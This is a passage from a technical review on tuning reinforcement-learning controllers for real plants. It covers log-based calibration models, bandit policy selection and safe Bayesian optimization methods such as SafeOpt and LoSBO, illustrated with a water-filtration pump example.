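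The model has to run for much longer than learned models usually do. Wang and colleagues note that a program that plans with a learned model might run it for 100 steps, whereas a calibration model has to last for an entire training run. A model that takes its own predictions as input can drift. If every step adds an error of 0.01 bar in the same direction, the predicted pressure is wrong by 10 bar after 1,000 steps. (The simulation lemma expresses the same worry as an error bound that grows with the square of the run's length.)

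Even a long simulated run usually covers only early learning. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the method to work best for hyperparameters whose influence fades, such as an initial learning rate that the algorithm later adjusts. The method may be less reliable for hyperparameters that stay constant. In experiments by Mesbahi and colleagues, settings that performed best in a short trial failed over a long deployment.

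### One step inside a nearest-neighbour model

To prevent drift, Wang and colleagues use a model that returns only states recorded in the log. It consists of the log and a rule for moving from one record to another. When the controller picks an action, the model finds the k records (3 by default) with that action whose states are most similar to the current one. It draws one of them at random, favouring the closest, and returns that record's reward and next state.

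With three neighbours at distances d₁, d₂ and d₃, each gets the weight 1 − dᵢ/(d₁ + d₂ + d₃). The weights add up to 2, so Coblin (2024), in *Calibration Models for Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divides them by their sum to get probabilities. Suppose the membrane pressure is 1.30 bar and the controller chooses the slow speed. The three closest slow-speed records might be these:

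| Record | Distance | Weight | Probability | Reward | Next pressure (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.875 | 44% | −0.4 | 1.31 |
| B | 2 | 0.750 | 37% | −0.5 | 1.33 |
| C | 5 | 0.375 | 19% | −0.9 | 1.20 |

If the program draws B, the controller receives a reward of −0.5, and the new state is the one that followed B in the log, including all its other sensor readings. The controller picks its next action from that state and the search repeats, so a simulated run is a sequence of logged states in a new order.

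The program picks one of the neighbours at random instead of averaging them, because averaging a moment before cleaning with a moment after it might produce a state that never occurs. With k = 3, even a record that matches the current state exactly has only a 50% chance of being picked. Some randomness seems to be necessary, though, because the simulated runs became less stable when Coblin removed it by setting k to 1.

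The method relies heavily on its measure of similarity. In a maze, two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close on the map but many steps apart. The pump's pressure might likewise read 1.30 bar both while the membrane slowly clogs and halfway through a cleaning cycle, with very different readings a minute later. Wang and colleagues therefore train a neural network, ψ, that turns each state into a list of numbers, and they measure the squared distance between these lists. Training minimises

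Σ ‖ψ(sₜ) − ψ(sₜ₊₁)‖² + Σ [(ψ(sᵢ)·ψ(sⱼ))² − ‖ψ(sᵢ)‖² − ‖ψ(sⱼ)‖²].

The left-hand sum pulls the lists of consecutive states together. In the right-hand sum, which covers randomly drawn pairs of states, the squared product pushes the lists in each pair towards right angles, and the negative terms stop the network from shrinking every list to zero. The result approximates a *Laplacian representation*, named after a matrix that describes which states are connected.

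This network has its own hyperparameters. Held-out parts of the log help in choosing them, but Coblin found that networks with similar held-out scores could produce simulated runs of very different quality. Choosing the hyperparameters therefore also required comparing the simulated runs with real sensor curves.

Sometimes the log contains no similar record with the chosen action, perhaps because the operators never used the fast speed at this pressure. If the closest record is beyond a set threshold, the program ends the episode and gives the controller the lowest return in the log, so the controller soon learns to avoid that action.

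Pessimism about unknown actions has a different purpose in the model than in a fixed policy, because simulated actions can't damage the real plant. If the model gave unknown actions high rewards, the controller might spend most of its simulated time collecting the same reward, and the engineer would then choose hyperparameters that suit this artificial task. But a deployed controller may need to explore, and Wang and colleagues say that optimism could also be sensible, depending on the plant and the hyperparameters.

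### Tests on simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on small simulated tasks that they treated as real plants. In Acrobot, the controller swings up a two-link arm by applying torque at the middle joint. In Puddle World, it crosses a square map while avoiding puddles. The controller was simple and used no neural network. Its 54 settings varied the learning rate, the momentum in the updates, the randomness in the choice of actions, and the initial value estimates.

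The researchers measured each setting's actual performance by running it 30 times on the task. On Acrobot, this took 54 settings × 30 runs × 15,000 steps = 24.3 million steps. They then built calibration models from logs of only 5,000 steps from a nearly optimal controller, and repeated this with 30 different logs. On both tasks, the nearest-neighbour model led to the same settings as the full sweep. Neural-network models sometimes led to good settings but often to poor ones.

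The researchers also trained fixed policies from the same logs. These policies generally did worse than a controller that learned on the task with randomly chosen settings. On these two tasks, 5,000 records were therefore too few to train a good policy but enough to choose good settings.

Even 500 steps from a mediocre controller were enough, though they covered only two or three episodes in Acrobot and eight to ten in Puddle World. The skill of the controller that produced the data also made little difference. Wang and colleagues don't find this surprising, because neither task requires much exploration.

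In another experiment, they doubled the length and mass of the arm's upper link after collecting the log. A controller that learned from scratch on the altered arm, using the settings chosen from the old log, beat three fixed policies: one trained on the original arm, one trained inside the calibration model, and one trained directly from the log. This is encouraging for plants whose equipment wears, but because the comparison included only fixed policies, it mainly shows the benefit of learning during operation. It doesn't show how close the chosen settings were to the best ones for the altered arm.

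To test whether a more thorough search would merely find settings that exploit a model's errors, the researchers replaced the grid of listed values with three methods that search continuous ranges, including plain random search. They tuned two hyperparameters in models built from the 500-step logs. All three methods found settings that worked better on the task than those chosen from the grid using the models. Some even beat the grid setting that did best in trials on the task itself. With only two hyperparameters there may have been little to exploit, so this is weaker evidence about searches over ten.

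### Logs from a controller that rarely fails

The method failed on Cartpole, in which the controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The controller receives a negative reward when the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, and zero otherwise. Wang and colleagues built models from 10,000-step logs of three controllers:

| Controller that produced the log | Falls in the log | What happened in the model |
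|---|---|---|
| Nearly optimal | 40–50 | The pole never fell, and most settings looked excellent |
| Medium | 80–125 | Many settings looked better than they were |
| Random | 400–500 | Settings had a wide range of scores, some of them probably too low |

The settings chosen from the good and medium controllers' logs did badly on the task. Those chosen from the random controller's log did somewhat better, but they still did poorly because that log contained no long stretches of balancing.

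The pole never fell in the model, even though the log used to build it contained at least 40 falls. To reproduce a fall, the program has to draw a series of records in which the pole tilts further and further. At each step it may instead draw a neighbouring record in which the controller caught the pole, which is probably what happened.

The pump's log could have the same fault. If the operators slow the pump whenever the pressure rises, the log will contain few emergency shutdowns. In a model built from it, a controller that changes speed wildly may look as good as a cautious one. Before installing anything, the owner can check whether nearly all settings get the same score, which is a warning sign. The settings might really be equally good, but she can't tell from the model.

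Wang and colleagues suggest extracting an initial policy from the log by imitation and starting from it both in the model and on the plant. The controller would then be able to balance the pole from the start, and the comparison would show how well each setting improves on that policy. They did not test this.

### Sensor data from Drayton Valley

Coblin and colleagues were the first to try calibration models on data from an industrial plant, in a study for an August 2026 conference in Montréal. The data came from the membrane-filtration pilot in Drayton Valley, a miniature plant that receives the same incoming water as the town's full-scale one. **The learning program only made predictions. It set no pump speeds or chemical doses, so the study did not test whether the models reproduce the effects of actions.**

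The program had to predict the discounted sum of a sensor's future readings. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one reading a second, 95% of the weight falls on the next five minutes. *GVFs in the Real World*, an earlier study at this plant, used the same kind of prediction. It trained programs on logged data, then compared one that stopped learning with one that kept learning from live readings. It found that continued learning was important because the plant keeps changing, and continued learning requires a suitable learning rate.

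Coblin and colleagues began with one week of data, about 350,000 records. After they removed sensors with constant or missing readings and prepared the data, each record had 142 numbers. They focused on three sensors, which measured membrane pressure and the temperature and cloudiness of the incoming water.

They compared four models. Two used nearest neighbours, one with the Laplacian distance and the other with the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between readings. The other two, a feedforward network and a GRU, were neural networks that predicted the next reading. A GRU has a memory of earlier readings.

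Each nearest-neighbour model was an ensemble of five copies, each built without a different fifth of the data. The researchers ranked the learning rates in every copy and judged each one by its worst rank. For example, if three copies rank learning rates A, B and C as (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), the worst ranks are 2, 2 and 3, so A and B tie even though two of the three copies prefer A. This method guards against choosing a learning rate that looks good in only some copies, but it discards information about how large the differences are.

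The researchers ran each model for 30,000 steps, or more than eight hours of plant time. The nearest-neighbour models produced pressure curves that resembled the real ones, and the Laplacian version's curves matched better. The nearest-neighbour models were less accurate for the other two sensors. The neural networks tended to break down after about 50 to 100 steps.

To get a reference ranking of the learning rates, the researchers replayed held-out sensor data in its original order to a prediction program and measured the program's error at each rate. Both nearest-neighbour models generally ranked the learning rates correctly. The Euclidean version agreed best with the replayed data for temperature and cloudiness, although its simulated curves had looked less realistic. The Laplacian version may have done worse because the researchers had tuned its distance measure for the pressure sensor.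 Neither neural network ranked the learning rates reliably.

These rankings were probably not very hard to get right. Coblin's thesis reports that for pressure, learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 worked about equally well on the replayed data, as did everything from 0.00001 to 0.01 for temperature. A model that only avoided the extremes would have led to a good choice. These results fit Wang and colleagues' hypothesis of a broad group of good settings, but we can infer little from them about how well the models would do when only a narrow range works.

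### A year of data and a change of season

A week of records can't contain a spring thaw, so Coblin and colleagues also built a nearest-neighbour model from a full year of records (end of March 2022 to end of March 2023). They kept every tenth record out of 32 million. Building the look-up table took about ten hours on an ordinary four-core processor, but each simulated step then needs only a quick look-up.

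They compared this model with the one-week model on data from April, May and July 2023. They measured accuracy with *dynamic time warping*, which stretches and compresses the time axis to line up two curves, so a curve with the right shape isn't penalised much for being late. They tried four of the standard rules for how much stretching to allow. Under all four, the year-long model was better for temperature and the one-week model was better for cloudiness. The one-week model was also better for pressure under three of the four. The year-long model produced a wider variety of pressure and temperature patterns, but more data didn't reliably make the simulated curves more accurate.

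A plant with a year of logs would seldom start with an untrained program. In the next experiment, the researchers trained a program on the first six months of data to predict pressure and built a calibration model from the other six. They used the model to choose the learning rate for the program's continued learning in a later month.

Small learning rates worked well on replayed data from April, only a week after the logs ended, because little had changed. The smallest ones did worse in the later test months because the program had to adapt more. The calibration model favoured learning rates of roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 regardless of the month. It reflected that conditions change, but not how much they had changed by a particular month.

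The researchers tried to steer the model by starting its runs from the logged states that most resembled the target month. This was a best case because it requires future readings, yet it made little difference, possibly because a chain of random jumps soon leads away from its starting state. They suggest that a real plant could use its most recent readings instead, but these seem unlikely to be enough, given how little the future readings helped.

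Coblin also tried using the full year of data both to train the initial policy and to build the calibration model. Tuning on that model gave a learning rate of 0.000001 for every month, probably because the policy had already been trained on the same data and had little left to learn. An engineer who trains an initial policy from her logs should therefore build the calibration model from a different part of them. Otherwise she is likely to choose a learning rate that is too low for a plant that changes.

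### Why a poor forecast can still give a good ranking

Suppose the membrane pressure rises and falls smoothly between 1 and 2 bar once an hour. One model reproduces this curve half an hour late, so it predicts a trough at every peak. Its root-mean-square error is 0.71 bar, compared with 0.35 bar for a model that always predicts 1.5 bar. The late model is still much better for choosing a learning rate, because a program that learns from it has to follow changes as large and as fast as the real ones. The constant model has no changes to follow, so a learning rate far too low for the plant could look fine.

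Coblin's simulated experiments on Acrobot show the same weakness in forecast error. Over 500 steps, a deliberately useless model that never left its starting state had about the same error as the four real models. Yet seven learning rates ranked in much the same order on the real models as on the task. A neural network trained on a log with poor coverage had a slightly lower error than one trained on a good log, although its simulated arm moved quite differently from Acrobot's. How often a model visited each region of states was a better guide to its quality.

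A ranking can go wrong when the model's errors help some settings more than others. In another of Coblin's experiments, a controller had to find its way through four rooms, and the hyperparameter set how much it explored. The neural-network model let the controller walk into walls but ranked the settings about right. The nearest-neighbour models never put the controller inside a wall but sometimes moved it further in one step than the rules allowed. They favoured an exploration setting of 0.2, while the best values on the task were 0.35 and 0.5. Coblin suggests that the long jumps made the goal easier to reach, so the controller needed less exploration, but did not test this.

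Nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which errors are harmless. On the plant's pressure data, the GRU's forecasts soon settled near a constant value, which should have hidden the differences between learning rates. Coblin nevertheless judged the GRU's ranking for pressure to be roughly right in a thesis. The 2026 study describes the rankings from both neural networks as poor, so this case is doubtful. Coblin and colleagues list how accurate a model must be to produce a good ranking among their open questions.

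A realistic-looking pressure curve is therefore weak evidence that a calibration model will lead the pump's owner to good hyperparameters. She should also check whether the model reproduces the events that distinguish good settings from bad ones, such as shutdowns, and whether the hyperparameter affects how often the controller tries unfamiliar actions.

### Effects of actions

Predictions don't change the water, so replaying recorded data gives a prediction program the same readings it would have received live. This is why replay could serve as the reference at Drayton Valley. It also means that an engineer with a pure prediction task could choose the learning rate by replay, without a calibration model. A controller does need a calibration model, because a different pump speed changes all the readings that follow, and the log contains only what followed the operators' choices. The study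 shows that nearest-neighbour models can imitate some of a plant's sensor readings over many hours, but it doesn't test the harder task of predicting what would follow choices the operators didn't make.

If the pump has a few fixed speeds, the program can search only the records with the chosen speed. If the speed varies continuously, the distance measure has to combine differences in state and in action, and Coblin's version gives every number equal weight. The Laplacian representation at Drayton Valley has 64 numbers per state. If they and the pump speed all run from 0 to 1, the difference between 60% and 80% speed adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared distance, the same as a difference of just 0.025 in each of the 64 state numbers. The closest records could therefore have quite different pump speeds, and the model would underestimate the effect of speed. Coblin recommends further work on this.

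Health researchers have used simulators built from logged data to design the learning program for HeartSteps, a phone-based system that suggests walks, as Gazi and colleagues describe. In its first trial, the system decided at random, with 60–40 odds, whether to send a suggestion. The designers used the data to build simulation environments and compare possible versions of the program. The version they then deployed kept learning from each user. Its users had mildly raised blood pressure, unlike the healthy, inactive adults in the first trial. Gazi and colleagues say that researchers have little systematic understanding of how well such design choices carry over when conditions change.

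HeartSteps chose at random who received a suggestion, so its log shows what happened with and without one in similar situations. Most plant logs lack this randomization. If the pump's operators varied its speed at random for a few weeks, within limits known to be safe, their log would be much more useful for building a calibration model.

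## Tuning with a few trials on the real machine

The pump owner can use logs and learned models to shorten her list of candidates, but they aren't reliable enough to identify the best one. A few days of trials on the real pump might be. If a bad trial would only waste electricity, she can try any candidate and compare the results. But if it could tear the membrane, she has to predict that each trial will be safe before she runs it.

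### Spending a fixed budget on candidate policies

Researchers who tune policies in a simulator rarely report how many trials that took. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, propose a protocol that counts these trials. They define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each hyperparameter, so that nobody can adjust the range for each new task. The protocol then works as follows:

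1. Draw hyperparameter settings at random from the range and train a policy with each (20 policies in their experiments). Run every policy for many episodes and save the returns.
2. Pick eight of the policies at random and let a *bandit algorithm* decide which to try next. (The name comes from slot machines with unknown payouts.) Each trial draws one of that policy's saved returns.
3. After each trial, note which policy looks best and look up its true average return.
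4. Repeat this 500 times with different random picks, and average the results.

This gives a curve showing how good the chosen policy is after each trial. A method whose curve rises early suits someone who can run only a few trials.

The default bandit uses an *upper confidence bound*. It always runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the average return so far plus a bonus for having had few trials. A common form of the bonus is c√(ln n / nᵢ), where n is the total number of trials, nᵢ is the number for this policy, and c sets the amount of exploration. Suppose the pump's owner has three policies and six day-long trials, and sets c to 20:

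| Day | Policy run | Return | Bound for A | Bound for B | Bound for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A, B, C | 70, 62, 40 | 91 | 83 | 61 |
| 4 | A | 50 | 77 | 86 | 64 |
| 5 | B | 66 | 78 | 82 | 65 |
| 6 | B | 65 | 79 | 80 | 67 |

If she had stopped after three days, she would have installed A, which had been lucky. After six days, B had the highest average, 64 against 60 for A. The bandit used only one day on C, whereas a plan of two days for each policy would have used a second.

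Jackson and colleagues give the bandit only one episode's return per trial because repeated runs are expensive on real equipment. Single-episode scores exposed a problem that more precise scores would hide. On one dataset for a simulated hopper, several policies trained with ReBRAC had mediocre average returns, but their best episodes beat those of reliably good policies. In the early trials, the bandit became more likely to prefer one of these "distractor policies" as it tried more candidates, so the performance of its chosen policy dipped before it rose.

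Testing each policy only once can make an erratic policy look better than a steady one with a higher average. Suppose one policy earns 80 every day, while seven others each earn 100 on three days in ten and 50 on the rest, an average of 65. After one day's trial each of the steady policy and one erratic policy, the erratic one looks better 30% of the time. After one day's trial of all eight, at least one erratic policy looks better than the steady one 92% of the time. An owner with eight days for trials might therefore do better to test four candidates twice each than eight candidates once.

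The best algorithm depended on the dataset and the budget. Across nine datasets and ten algorithms, ReBRAC ranked first for at least one trial budget on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. On the datasets that didn't involve walking or running robots, three algorithms that train policies inside learned models (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth or beat behaviour cloning at any budget. The researchers then combined parts of ReBRAC and IQL into a new algorithm, TD3-AWR. It had more hyperparameters to tune, which should be a handicap when trials are few, but it beat ReBRAC on some datasets after only a few trials. In an earlier study of tuning budgets, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) favoured behaviour cloning over all its competitors, but they assumed that each trial measures a policy's return accurately.

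These curves come from simulators and show the performance of only the policy that the bandit finally chooses. The pump supplies the town's water during the trials too, so its owner should count the return lost on days when a trial performs badly. If A happens to run in clear water and B after a storm, the bandit will overestimate A relative to B.

She can save trials by starting from what the logs already suggest. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which Jackson and colleagues cite as an earlier use of bandits for this purpose, begins with estimates from off-policy evaluation and then chooses which policies to run. It also assumes that policies which choose similar actions in the logged states will earn similar returns, so a trial of one policy is evidence about its neighbours. Suppose fitted Q evaluation predicts a return of 80 for a policy, with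 a typical error of 20, and a day's trial gives 60, with a typical error of 10. If the errors are independent, the best combined estimate weights each figure by one over its squared error. That gives the trial four times the weight of the prediction, and the combined estimate is 64. The prediction counts for little after one trial, but it helps decide which of 50 policies deserve a trial at all. (TOReL goes further and uses no trials at all.)

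### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

A bandit algorithm learns that a policy is bad by running it. Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 for cases where even one bad trial is unacceptable. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to handle several safety limits, separate from the performance score. The engineer chooses a few controller parameters to tune, a performance score, and one or more safety quantities that must stay at or above zero. She also needs at least one setting already known to be safe.

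SafeOpt predicts the results of untried settings with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which nearby settings tend to have similar results. Before any trials, the predicted result at every setting has mean zero and standard deviation κ. The correlation ρ between the results at two settings falls with the distance d between them, for example as ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the *length scale* ℓ sets how far apart two settings can be while a result at one still helps predict the other. After one accurate measurement y, the estimate at another setting is ρy, with standard deviation κ√(1 − ρ²). The estimate is therefore close to y and almost certain near the measured setting, but returns to zero with standard deviation κ far away.

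Each round has five steps:

1. Compute an interval for every quantity at every setting, usually the estimate plus or minus two standard deviations.
2. Form the *safe set*, which contains the settings whose safety quantities are all at or above zero even at the lower end of their intervals.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might perform best, because the upper end of their performance interval is at least as high as the best lower end.
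4. Also find the settings that might enlarge the safe set, because a favourable result there would show that further settings are safe.
5. Among the settings found in steps 3 and 4, run the one with the widest interval, and update the model.

Suppose the pump's controller has one gain, which sets how strongly it reacts to changes in tank level. The old controller uses a gain of 1.0, and the owner wants to try values up to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. The safety quantity is the margin between the day's highest membrane pressure and its limit. With the old gain, the margin is 0.6 bar. She sets κ to 0.5 bar for the margin and 5 percentage points for the electricity saving, and the length scale to 0.5 for both. The model then gives:

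| Gain | Estimated margin (bar) | Interval for the margin (bar) | Interval for the saving | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | measured | 0% | Yes |
| 1.1 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | −2.0% to 2.0% | Yes |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.17 to 0.94 | −3.8% to 3.8% | Yes |
| 1.3 | 0.50 | −0.05 to 1.05 | −5.5% to 5.5% | No |

SafeOpt tries a gain of 1.2, which has the widest intervals in the safe set. Suppose the margin is 0.4 bar and the pump saves 4%. The updated interval for the margin at 1.3 is 0.20 to 0.36 bar, so 1.3 joins the safe set. A gain of 1.4 stays out because the lower end of its interval is −0.03 bar. A gain of 1.1 is no longer worth trying, because its predicted saving is at most 2.3% and the trial would not help enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt therefore tries 1.3 next.

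At first, the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so SafeOpt mostly expands the set. Once the measured margins get small, it alternates between testing the edge and refining the best settings inside it. SafeOpt never crosses a band of unsafe settings, so it can miss a better controller on the other side.

### Trials on a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested SafeOpt on a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, which they tracked with overhead cameras. They had no model of its built-in proprietary controller. In the first experiment, SafeOpt tuned two gains of an outer controller that moved the drone one metre sideways in five-second trials. The starting gains were poor and close to instability, and the search range deliberately included gains that were certain to crash the drone. The only safety condition was that no trial should perform much worse than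 the starting controller. After 30 trials, SafeOpt had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no trial had violated the condition.

The same kind of condition failed in the second experiment. This time the controller was nonlinear, and the performance score was the average position error, with no penalty on violent movements. Faster reactions reduced the error, so SafeOpt moved towards increasingly aggressive settings. These settings also amplified measurement noise, and the drone eventually had a serious crash. The researchers then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate. With this limit, SafeOpt stopped before reaching the dangerous settings and improved the controller by increasing its damping instead.

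The crash happened because the engineers had specified the wrong safety quantity, not because of an error in the statistics. The pump's owner could make the same mistake by limiting only average pressure, since a controller might stay within that limit while causing short pressure spikes.

In a further experiment, the drone flew circles at one metre per second, and SafeOpt used those results to raise the speed to 1.8 metres per second without violating its limits. It treated speed as a *context*, a condition that affects the results but that SafeOpt doesn't tune. For the pump, water temperature could be a context, so that a trial in April would also provide evidence about May. In each context, the method needs at least one setting known to be safe. There might be no such setting in a spring flood unlike anything in the trials, and an operator would then have to take over.

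### A guarantee that depends on an unknown number

SafeOpt comes with a proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of its trials violates a limit, provided that the intervals are wide enough. Berkenkamp and colleagues show that it is enough to extend them on each side by

β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

standard deviations. Here σ describes the measurement noise and γ is the most information that the trials so far could have provided. B is an upper limit on the *norm* of the unknown function, a number that measures how large and how irregular the function is, given the model's length scale.

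Suppose the margin is one κ above zero at one gain and one κ below zero at another. With the pump's length scale of 0.5, the norm is at least 1.4 if the two gains are far apart. If they are only 0.2 apart, the margin has to fall much faster, and the norm is at least 5.1. The owner can't know which bound applies without trying gains on both sides of the drop, including an unsafe one.

In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the formula with a constant β of 2, because the proven value can be impractically cautious. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used a substitute like this, typically 2, 3 or 4. The proof doesn't cover these constants. To see whether this matters, they generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times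 per function, with 20 trials per run. The table gives final performance as the share of the possible improvement above the safety limit that the chosen setting achieved. It also includes LoSBO, their alternative to SafeOpt.

| Version | Exploration never started | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 89% |
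| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30% | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68% | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 91% |

With the correct norm, SafeOpt's safety guarantee held, but almost a third of the runs failed to start exploring. This would happen in the pump example if β were 10 instead of 2, because the lower end of the interval at a gain of 1.1 would be −0.40 bar and SafeOpt would never leave the old gain. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem for an engineer who doesn't know the norm, because two thirds of the runs failed to start exploring when the guess was twice the true value.

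Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive a numerical bound on it from what she knows about a machine. Safety also depends on the model's other settings. When they gave SafeOpt the correct norm but a length scale four times too long, a substantial share of runs violated the safety limit. They conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, is cautious but doesn't guarantee safety.

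The percentages come from artificial functions that rise and fall many times over the search range, and a pump's response to its gain may well be smoother. The violation rate on a real machine could be much lower than 4%, or higher. The quadrotor's four runs without a violation are too few to tell, because if every tuning run had a 4% chance of a violation, four in a row would still finish without one 85% of the time.

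### Replacing the norm with a limit on steepness

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization) bases its guarantee on two quantities that are easier to interpret: a *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that the safety quantity can change per unit change in the parameter, and a bound E on the measurement error. Suppose a setting is safe when its safety quantity is at least zero. If a trial gives a reading y, then every setting within a distance of (y − E)/L from the one tested is also safe. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process, but only to choose which of the safe settings to try next.

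If the owner believes the margin can't change by more than 2 bar per unit of gain and the reading is accurate to 0.05 bar, a margin of 0.6 bar at a gain of 1.0 makes every gain up to 1.275 safe. She tries 1.2 and measures 0.4 bar, which extends the safe range to 1.375. As long as both assumptions hold, no trial can violate the limit, so she can adjust β for faster progress.

If they don't hold, the guarantee no longer applies. For example, if the membrane started to behave differently beyond 1.2 and the margin fell at 5 bar per unit, a trial at 1.3 would leave a margin of −0.1 bar. The first two trials would not reveal this, since the margin fell at only 1 bar per unit between them.

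In the experiments with artificial functions, LoSBO had no violations and the best final performance. However, the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, whereas an engineer has to guess it. They also have no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting, though it explored well in all their tests. A noisy reading near the limit can falsely indicate a violation and trigger an emergency stop. The researchers avoided this by setting E to twice the largest possible error.

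Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or from an accurate simulation. An owner without a simulator can't use the second option. Physical knowledge may be enough for a single pump and pipe, where standard equations relate flow to pressure, but it's harder to apply to the gain of a controller that reacts to several sensors. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L from trials doesn't solve the problem in this setting, because those trials would already have to be safe.

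### Estimating the norm during the trials

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, kept the norm and tried to estimate it from the trials. The norm of the curve that the Gaussian process fits to the data tends to be too low an estimate, because the curve is smooth wherever there are no data. They trained a neural network to correct this estimate. They then generated random functions that agreed with the measurements and required the estimate to exceed the average norm of these functions by a safety allowance. Their proof assumes that the average norm of such random functions is at least as large as the true norm.

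In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) changed the rule for estimating the norm. They generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements, sort them by norm, and use a value near the top of the list, skipping roughly the 80 largest norms at the confidence levels they chose. The estimate falls as measurements accumulate, because the random functions then vary less. In a test on 200 artificial functions with known norms, the estimate was too low in two cases, or 1%, while the theory allowed 10%.

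They also estimate separate norms for small regions around the settings already tried. A controller's performance often changes most abruptly where it becomes unstable, and SafeOpt should never try those settings. Leaving them out of the calculation allows narrower intervals elsewhere. Because the algorithm handles one small region at a time, it can also tune more parameters.

In one experiment, they applied this kind of tuning to reinforcement-learning policies. They trained neural-network policies for six simulated machines, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot, and then changed the simulations, for example by adding wind. Instead of retraining the networks, they tuned a constant correction to each action, between one and eight numbers per machine. Their algorithm improved the return on all six without a violation. SafeOpt had frequent violations, such as crashes of the lander,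 when its guess for the norm was low, and it mostly explored too little or stopped early when the guess was high.

They also tuned two gains of a controller that balances a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a rod upright. Over 30 trials the controller improved considerably, and every trial was safe. This shows that the method can work on hardware, but one run of 30 trials is too short to estimate a failure rate.

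The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true function's distribution, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about the machine. The test on 200 functions can't check this belief, because the researchers generated those functions in a similar way. The researchers raise a similar objection to LoSBO: the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and the constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Whichever method the owner uses, she has to assume something about how abruptly the pump's behavior can worsen. One advantage of the Lipschitz constant is that it is a limit in bar per unit of gain, so an experienced operator can say whether it sounds plausible.

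### What safe tuning requires of the plant

All these methods need a safe controller to start from. A working plant's existing controller is usually safe, but a newly trained policy can resemble it and still be unsafe. The researchers got safe starting policies for the lander and the other simulated machines by first training in a simulator. Without a simulator, the owner could start with the old controller and add a learned correction that begins at zero.

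The number of parameters has to be small. SafeOpt and LoSBO normally check every point on a grid. With 20 values per parameter, the grid has 400 points for two parameters, 8,000 for three and 25.6 billion for eight. Fiedler and colleagues describe such algorithms as impractical beyond about three parameters. Their variant without a grid, LoS-GP-UCB, ran on test functions with up to ten parameters, but a neural-network policy has thousands of weights. Even where the computation is feasible, a handful of trials gives little information about a ten-dimensional space.

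None of these experiments tuned the hyperparameters of a controller that keeps learning. To test a learning rate safely, the owner would have to treat a whole period of learning as one trial and limit the worst pressure during it. Learning runs vary with the seed, so a good margin in one period is weaker evidence about the next than it would be for a fixed gain. She would probably need much wider intervals, and exploration might never start.

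If a failed trial causes no lasting damage, these precautions may not be worthwhile. When a crash only means picking up the robot and starting again, Fiedler and colleagues recommend algorithms that allow occasional crashes and learn from them. Taking more risks during exploration can then lead to a better controller.

For dangerous trials, the safety quantity has to give a warning at settings that are still harmless. The quadrotor's rotation speed rose before the drone crashed, which gave SafeOpt something to extrapolate from. If a membrane shows no change up to 2 bar and tears at 2.1, a method that records only whether it tore has nothing to learn from until it's too late. The owner would have to limit the pressure itself, using the manufacturer's rating. A run-time safeguard can also hand control back to the old controller in the middle of a trial, and some versions of SafeOpt include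 such a backup. (Methods that explore with a Lyapunov function check the plant's state during operation instead of scoring whole trials.)

Trials must also be long enough for the danger to appear. Tokmak and colleagues mention a system whose error is multiplied by the same factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9999 the error shrinks toward zero, and with 1.0001 it grows without limit. After 100 steps, the errors are 0.99 and 1.01 times their starting values, a difference that sensor noise could easily hide. After 100,000 steps, or 28 hours at one step per second, the first error has almost vanished and the second has grown 22,000-fold. The membrane that clogs over six weeks poses the same problem. The owner can't test every setting for six weeks, but she could limit the day-to-day rise in pressure at the same flow, which she can measure long before the membrane is blocked.

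## Robot experiments on learning time

SafeOpt tunes a few parameters in an existing controller. Other researchers have let physical robots learn whole neural-network policies by trial and error, and some of these robots now need only an hour or two. That is far less than the ten years a full hyperparameter sweep would take on real equipment, partly because robots now learn more from each trial and partly because published training times usually exclude hyperparameter tuning.

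Later robot experiments built on three projects. PILCO (2011) learned a statistical model of a real cart and pendulum and improved its policy inside that model. DayDreamer (2022) took a similar approach on several robots, including a four-legged one, using neural-network models from the same family as the later DreamerV3, which has fixed settings. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) taught a four-legged robot to walk by performing many updates for every recorded step, without learning a model.

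### Training with a person at the controls

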